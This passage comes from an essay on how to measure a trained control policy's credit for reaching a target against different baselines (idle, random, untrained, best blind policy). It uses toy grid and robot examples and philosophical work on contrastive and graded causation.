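They attribute the small losses to a lack of surprises. If the dynamics are deterministic and the policy knows them perfectly, it can calculate every future state from the first observation, so later observations add nothing. They tested this in an 11-by-11 grid of four rooms, where an agent had to reach a goal and stay there. When every action worked as intended, an optimal agent lost nothing by observing only at the start. The more often actions were replaced at random, the more it lost. Giving the agent an inaccurate model of a deterministic grid produced similar losses, because its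 prediction errors had the same effect as random events.

The timing of an observation can matter more than the number of observations. In one run of the cup-catching task, the important observation came at about step 20, when the ball was certain to land in the cup. The policy needed no observations after that. In a task of swinging a pole upright on a cart, policies lost little reward when they went without observations for about 0.7 seconds after the pole was up, because good policies barely moved the cart then. Nothing disturbed the pole in these simulations, and a gust of wind during those 0.7 seconds could have changed the result.

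Krishna and colleagues also compared policies from different stages of training on the wheel-spinning and block-pushing tasks. When observations became less frequent, the fully trained policies lost a smaller share of their reward than the early ones. This may be partly because the experimenters measured each loss relative to the policy's own normal reward, so the same loss is a larger share for a weak policy. But the result also suggests that training can make a policy both better at the task and less dependent on observation. The total credit for training could then rise while the share that comes from observing falls.

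## Is any baseline privileged?

In the undisturbed five-cell row, the trained policy's credit is 0 against the best schedule, 0.4 against the no-op policy, 0.667 against the random policy and 1 against constant L. A baseline would be privileged if it gave the right number whatever the analyst wanted to know. There are serious arguments for four baselines. Each argument has one premise about what credit is for and another that the baseline leaves out exactly that, and its conclusion is that the analyst should measure credit against that baseline.

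| Baseline | What credit is for | Why this baseline leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | Whatever would be missing without the agent | An idle agent has the same effect as no agent |
| Random | Knowing which actions are good | Without that knowledge, all actions are equally likely |
| Untrained | The effect of training | The untrained network differs from the trained one only in its training |
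| Best blind policy | Using information about the state | Nothing can beat it without such information |

There is no comparable argument for privileging a frozen checkpoint, because its score depends on when it was saved. There isn't one for a constant action either, unless that action is the idle one or the best one.

### Idle, absent or replaced

The discussion of Wentworth's theorem raised a problem for the premise that an idle agent has the same effect as no agent. The theorem starts from the optimizer's output, so its reference case needs a distribution for that output when there is no optimizer. tgbrooks, who had objected to assuming random key presses in a game that nobody is playing, asked what such a distribution could mean and admitted having no answer for Wentworth's box with the marble.

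The objection is a good reason to prefer the no-op policy to the random one in a game, but an idle player is still different from an absent one. An idle character stands in the game world, where monsters can attack it and teammates may wait for it. Neither would happen if the player had never logged in, and if the team had needed a fifth member, somebody else would have taken the place.

Different baselines can give the trained policy very different amounts of credit for convergence. Suppose a robot clears fallen boxes from a warehouse aisle, and the target is a passable aisle. With the trained policy, the aisle is passable 95 percent of the time.

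| What happens instead | Aisle passable | Trained policy's credit |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stands idle in the aisle | 0% | 0.95 |
| There is no robot, and staff clear the boxes | 80% | 0.15 |
| An older robot does the job | 90% | 0.05 |

Most of the 0.95 is credit for not blocking the aisle. Removing the robot also changes more than the policy, because its body was part of the environment and the staff behave differently without it.

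An idle agent is equivalent to an absent one only if some action lets the environment evolve on its own and nothing else reacts to the agent's presence. The five-cell row meets both conditions, which makes N look like a natural zero there. In other systems, even the action that counts as idle depends on how the designer encoded the actions.

One reader of Wentworth's proof took the reference to be whatever would happen without the optimizer, and considered its origin outside the scope of his work, much like the origin of the probabilities in statistical mechanics. tgbrooks objected that the bound seemed too obvious to need a proof if the reference was uniformly random outputs, and was infinite if the reference was a constant output, and asked what a useful reference would be. A reply suggested an "instinctual" player, perhaps an n-gram model, which uses recordings of many players to predict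 each input from the few before it. This baseline replaces the optimizer with another agent instead of removing it. The replacement would reproduce some of the habits that make ordinary players competent, so the credit would measure how far a player exceeds those habits.

The other premise, that an agent gets credit for whatever would be missing without it, also has an awkward consequence. Suppose the row has a backup device that pushes the ball off a ledge if it has been there for ten steps. The no-op policy then scores 1 in the long run, so the trained policy's credit against it is 0. But the trained policy still makes every push, and the backup never acts while that policy is running. Philosophers call this pre-emption. The 0 correctly measures how much difference the trained policy makes, but it would be wrong as a measure of how much of the pushing the policy does.

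The post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried measuring each outcome's utility from the worst possible outcome, then finding the share of default expected utility that came from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. A reader wanted to build the null action into the formula by measuring from the default outcome instead, arguing that somebody who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 has surely done more optimizing than somebody who had $1,000,000 and left it alone. A reply pointed out that this would mean dividing by zero, because the denominator is the default expected utility minus the reference point, and the two would be equal. Subtracting the no-op policy's score avoids this problem, which comes from taking a share.

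### Ignorance about actions, policies and outcomes

The argument for the random policy relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. As duplicate buttons show, the result depends on the list of actions. Even with the list fixed at L, N and R, there are several things an analyst could be ignorant about:

| Equal probability for each | Baseline score | Trained policy's credit |
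|---|---|---|
| Action, drawn afresh at every step | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Deterministic policy | 0.235 | 0.765 |
| Constant action | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Final cell | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All four rows treat the possibilities alike, and ignorance is no reason to prefer the top one. The top row also describes a different situation from the others. An analyst may not know which policy would replace the trained one, but that replacement may well behave consistently. If it always plays the same action, it scores 0.6 or 0, and the average over the three possible actions is 0.2. A policy that draws a new action at every step gets off the ledges because it is inconsistent.

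The premise that the baseline should assume no knowledge is also doubtful. Analysts usually know a lot about the environment, and it isn't obvious why they should ignore what they know. An analyst who knows that the row slopes towards cell 2 would expect a replacement policy to benefit from the slope.

The random policy is the right baseline when the actual alternative to the trained policy is choosing at random. For example, if a laboratory would otherwise pick settings at random, the comparison measures the gain from using the trained policy.

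### Training, and what would have happened without it

The untrained network has a stronger claim to being privileged, because restoring the initial weights is a controlled experiment that changes only the weights. It is hard to find a better baseline for measuring what the changes to the weights achieved, though the analyst must still choose between the run's own initial weights and fresh ones.

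The argument is weaker if "the effect of training" means the difference from what would have happened if nobody had trained the network. The untrained network is a useful experimental control, but it is very unlikely that anyone would have connected a network with random weights to the heater. They would probably have bought an ordinary thermostat, and the trained policy's credit against a thermostat is 0.

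An experimenter can also vary parts of training separately. Using the random-reward copy from Shao and colleagues as the baseline varies only the information in the rewards, while using the original weights varies the whole training procedure. Both comparisons vary "only training", but they gave very different credits on MATH-500.

Someone deciding whether to keep a controller may not care whether its good behaviour came from the weights' initial values, from training, or from a designer who subtracted 20 from the thermometer reading.

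### What counts as blind

The argument for the best blind policy rests on the premise that nothing can beat this baseline without information about the state. That premise follows from the definitions of "best" and "blind", so it doesn't need the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, although the theorem seems to support the argument.

The premise that credit is only for using information about the state is much harder to defend. In the row with a 0.01 chance of a disturbance at each step, training might discover the repeated schedule that plays R, L and then 19 N's. This policy scores 0.807, far above the no-op policy's 0 and the random policy's 0.320, yet its credit against the best schedule is 0. Finding it took knowledge of the slopes and the disturbance rate. A baseline set by the best blind policy therefore includes a good deal of skill, even though it appears to need less than the trained policy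 does.

There are also degrees of blindness. Consider a policy whose sensor shows whether the ball is on a ledge but not which ledge. It plays N when the ball is in the middle, and on a ledge it plays R at even steps and L at odd ones. After a disturbance, its first push is right half the time. The ball then needs two undisturbed steps to reach cell 2, and otherwise it needs three, so the score is

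(0.99² + 0.99³) / 2 = 0.975

The trained policy scores 0.980. Of its 0.173 credit against the best repeated schedule, 0.168 comes from knowing whether the ball is on a ledge and only 0.005 from knowing which one. An analyst interested in the effect of knowing which ledge would choose the half-blind policy as the baseline. A completely blind policy is one of several useful baselines.

### The dispute over defaults

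Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued about whether a measure of optimization needs a default, and whether a measure with one can still describe the world.

One reader thought it obvious that a measure should allow for what would have happened anyway, and gave an example where simple counting fails. Suppose a list has 2 to the power 40 outcomes, and the laws of physics hold in one and break in various ways in the rest. If the preference ordering puts the broken worlds last, anything that leaves physics intact gets 40 bits, even a rock. The reader concluded that every measure needs a stated counterfactual, such as what would happen with no optimizer, or a distribution over what could stand in its place. Without one, the reader argued, a measure would still have a default, but a hidden one, and would only look objective. That seems right, since Yudkowsky's measure implicitly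 treats all five cells as equally likely when it counts outcomes in the five-cell row.

Garrett Baker distrusted such priors. He argued that if optimization is improbability, then learning how an agent works makes its results less surprising and so less optimized. It would also follow that a programmer who knows where an algorithm will end up has not written an optimization algorithm. One reply was that the relevant surprise is that of someone who believes there is no optimizer, whatever the programmer knows. Baker answered that a definition based on priors still seemed no more fundamental than defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. The response was that Yudkowsky had proposed a measure of optimization, not a definition, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

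Suppose someone believes that, without a tidying robot, a messy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy. If the robot tidies it, the result counts for 11 bits. Those bits depend on the person's beliefs about the room without the robot, not on uncertainty about the robot. If the person learns that a cleaner comes on half of all days, the probability without the robot rises to 1/2 and the robot's result drops to 1 bit, although the robot has not changed.

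A second critic pressed this point, arguing that the robot does tidy the room and someone with complete information would know that, so the world in which it doesn't exists only in people's heads. The best answer in the thread was to run an experiment instead of imagining worlds. The experimenter sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets it up the same way and records what happens without it. For a convergence score, this answers Baker's worry. Once an analyst states a baseline policy and a disturbance rate, the baseline's score is a fact about the loop, and two people with different prior beliefs will get the same result if they run the loop long enough.

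The experiment doesn't settle what should replace the robot in the room, which was the concern of the reader who called finding the default distribution the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a good default distribution should reflect that. But constructing one requires working out what makes some outcomes easier than others, which is close to what the measure was meant to find. Nobody in the thread produced a correct default, but this reader expected one to exist and thought it would be tricky, depending on both the world and the observer's description of it.

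Another participant suggested avoiding defaults by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of a state. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone believes, so a system might count as objectively optimized if its state's complexity falls. The participant was still working out the mathematics. Used to credit a policy, this measure would ignore the target as well as the baseline, since a room held steadily at 8 °C is as simple to describe as one held at 20 °C. The complexity also varies with the programming language by up to a constant, which would be much larger than the differences between five cells.

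### Causes and their contrasts

In a related debate in philosophy, Jonathan Schaffer's *Contrastive Causation* (2005) argues that causation relates four things instead of two: a cause, an alternative to that cause, an effect, and an alternative to that effect. In the five-cell row, running the trained policy rather than the no-op policy causes the ball to spend all of its time in cell 2 rather than 60 percent of it. Running the trained policy rather than the random policy causes the ball to spend all of its time there rather than 33 percent. Both claims are true, so the credits of 0.4 and 0.667 don't conflict.

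Schaffer treats absences the same way. If a gardener fails to water some flowers and naps instead, the nap is the actual event and watering is the contrast. This matches the problem with the no-op policy, because an environment "without the policy" always has something specific in the policy's place.

Many philosophers reject the four-place view and hold that causation relates two events, with contrasts affecting only which causes people mention. An analyst doesn't have to take a side, because a credit is the difference between two scores. Even if it is simply true that the trained policy caused the ball to settle, calculating its credit still requires a score from a baseline.

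Contrasts alone don't explain why some baselines seem sillier than others. If a plant dies of thirst, people blame the gardener who should have watered it, not a passing stranger, though it would have lived if either had watered it. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock (2015) handle such cases by ranking possible worlds from more to less normal. An alternative counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one. Normality can mean what usually happens, what rules or morals require, or how something works when it functions properly. It is quite normal for the gardener to water the plant, but not for a stranger to.

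This could explain why constant L looks like a poor baseline, since few people would install a controller that pushes left forever. But a strict application of the rule may give no credit to a thermostat that works as usual, if every alternative to it is less normal. Halpern and Hitchcock also offer a graded version, which uses normality to rank causes instead of excluding them.

Requiring the baseline to be normal narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it, because "normal" has more than one meaning. Suppose a trained policy controls an insulin pump and keeps patients' blood sugar in a safe range 80 percent of the time. Patients who follow the prescribed manual routine are in that range 70 percent of the time, but most patients skip some checks and are in it only 55 percent of the time. The policy's credit is 0.10 if "normal" means what doctors prescribe and 0.25 if it means what patients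 usually do. A regulator comparing two treatments and a clinic predicting its own results could reasonably choose different baselines.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, must be measured relative to a frame of reference. Earlier writers considered certain properties essential to agency, such as being a distinct individual and being the source of one's own actions. The paper argues that each of these depends on a prior choice, for instance where to draw the boundary around the system. The argument is philosophical and gives no numerical measure. An analyst measuring a policy's credit has already made some of those choices by separating policy from environment and choosing a target.

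Credit depends on the baseline in the way that speed depends on the frame of reference. A passenger's speed relative to the train differs from their speed relative to the ground, but this doesn't make speed a matter of opinion, because adding the train's speed converts the first into the second. Credit against one baseline can likewise be converted into credit against another by adding the difference between the two baselines' scores. But no frame of reference gives the true speed, and nothing in the arithmetic of credit makes one baseline the true one.

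### Crediting only the excess over the strongest baseline

An analyst who cannot defend a single baseline might state a set of them, B, and credit the policy only with what it adds to the best one:

C(π) − max C(b) over all b in B

This is the smallest credit the policy receives against any single baseline in the set. The policy adds at least this much convergence whichever of those baselines is right, so people who disagree about which one to use can still accept it as a lower bound. The bound may not hold for baselines outside the set.

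Adding a baseline can lower this credit but never raise it. In the row with disturbances, it falls as follows:

| Baseline added to the set | Its score | Credit over the strongest so far |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 0.980 |
| Random | 0.320 | 0.660 |
| Frozen checkpoint | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Best repeated schedule | 0.807 | 0.173 |
| Half-blind policy | 0.975 | 0.005 |
| A hand-written copy of the trained policy | 0.980 | 0 |

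If the set contains a policy as good as the trained one, the trained policy's credit is zero, and a better policy makes it negative, as the perfect schedule does on the flat row. Choosing a baseline therefore requires deciding which policies may enter the set. "Only policies that ignore the state" is a clear rule, but it relies on the argument for the best blind policy. "Only policies somebody might use" depends on what is normal.

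The rule also gives experimenters a reason to leave out strong baselines. A credit of 0.66 over two baselines looks better than 0.173 over four, and readers can only tell that the sets differ if they see which baselines were used.

With several environments, the analyst must decide whether to pick the strongest baseline separately in each. In the five-cell row, if the set contains only the no-op and random policies, the no-op policy is stronger without disturbances, at 0.6, and the random policy is stronger with them, at 0.320. Choosing separately gives an average baseline of 0.460 and a credit of 0.530. The better single policy across both environments is the random one, which averages only 0.327 and gives a credit of 0.663. Choosing separately therefore compares the trained policy with a combination that nobody could run without knowing in advance whether there will be disturbances.

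Another proposal in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was a scale on which the default gets 0 and the best possible result gets 1. For convergence scores, that is

(C(π) − C(b)) / (1 − C(b))

In the undisturbed row, the trained policy gets 1 against every baseline that scores below 1. For imperfect policies, the score depends on the baseline. The checkpoint, for example, gets 0.5 against the no-op policy and 0.7 against the random one. A perfect policy gets 1 even if the baseline already scores 0.99, because the scale measures how much of the remaining gap the policy closed, not how much it added.

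### Reporting all of them

The alternative is to report the score for every baseline in the set. This takes little space, because readers can subtract, divide or find the maximum themselves. It also loses no information, and an author can still emphasise one comparison while others check it against the rest.

A range such as "between 0.005 and 0.98" is a poor substitute for the full list of scores. It mainly reflects which baselines in the set were weakest and strongest, and it omits the scores in between, which are often more informative.

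In an older discussion of Yudkowsky's measure, a reader proposed describing a system through a series of simpler systems leading up to it and measuring each level's optimization only against the level below. Applying this to the disturbed row's scores gives each step's contribution. Moving at random instead of staying still adds 0.320, replacing random moves with the best repeated schedule adds 0.487, seeing whether the ball is on a ledge adds 0.168, and seeing which ledge adds 0.005. These sum to the trained policy's 0.980. Another order of levels could divide that total differently, so this breakdown is informative but not uniquely correct.

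### Does the question determine the baseline?

Perhaps the right baseline depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to switch a controller off needs to know what would happen without it, and someone deciding whether to upgrade needs the old version's score. The untrained network is the control for questions about training, and the best blind policy is the control for whether a task can be done without a sensor.

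This view handles most practical cases well, including some where the alternative is uncertain. Suppose that, in the disturbed row, operators without the trained policy would go back to the checkpoint with 70 percent probability and run nothing with 30 percent probability. The expected baseline score is 0.7 × 0.490 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.343, and the expected credit is 0.637. The calculation requires only an estimate of what the operators would do, not a principle about ignorance or absence.

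People's questions are often too vague to determine a single baseline, though, until someone specifies the decision at stake. "Does the policy need its sensor?" has at least two readings. If the sensor fails during operation and always shows cell 2, the trained policy plays N forever and scores 0 in the disturbed row, so the sensor adds 0.980. If the designers build the next version without a sensor, they can use the repeated schedule, so the sensor adds 0.173. An operator can use the first number to judge how much of the score a backup sensor could save, and a designer can use the second to decide whether to buy a sensor at all.

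When there is no decision or experiment behind them, questions like "How much of the convergence is the policy's own doing?" and "How good an optimizer is it?" leave open what would replace the policy. People can then agree on every score in the table and still disagree about the answers.

Even when a question determines the baseline, the answer can depend on whether credit is measured as a difference or a log ratio. Suppose the question is whether training added more on the sloped row or the flat one. The no-op and random baselines give different answers, but the untrained network is the natural choice because the question is about training. Averaged over all 243 deterministic policies, the untrained score is 0.235 on the sloped row and 76/405, or 0.188, on the flat one. The trained policies score 1 and 0.8, so training added more on the sloped row when measured by the difference, 0.765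 compared with 0.612. Measured by the log ratio, it added 2.09 bits on each.
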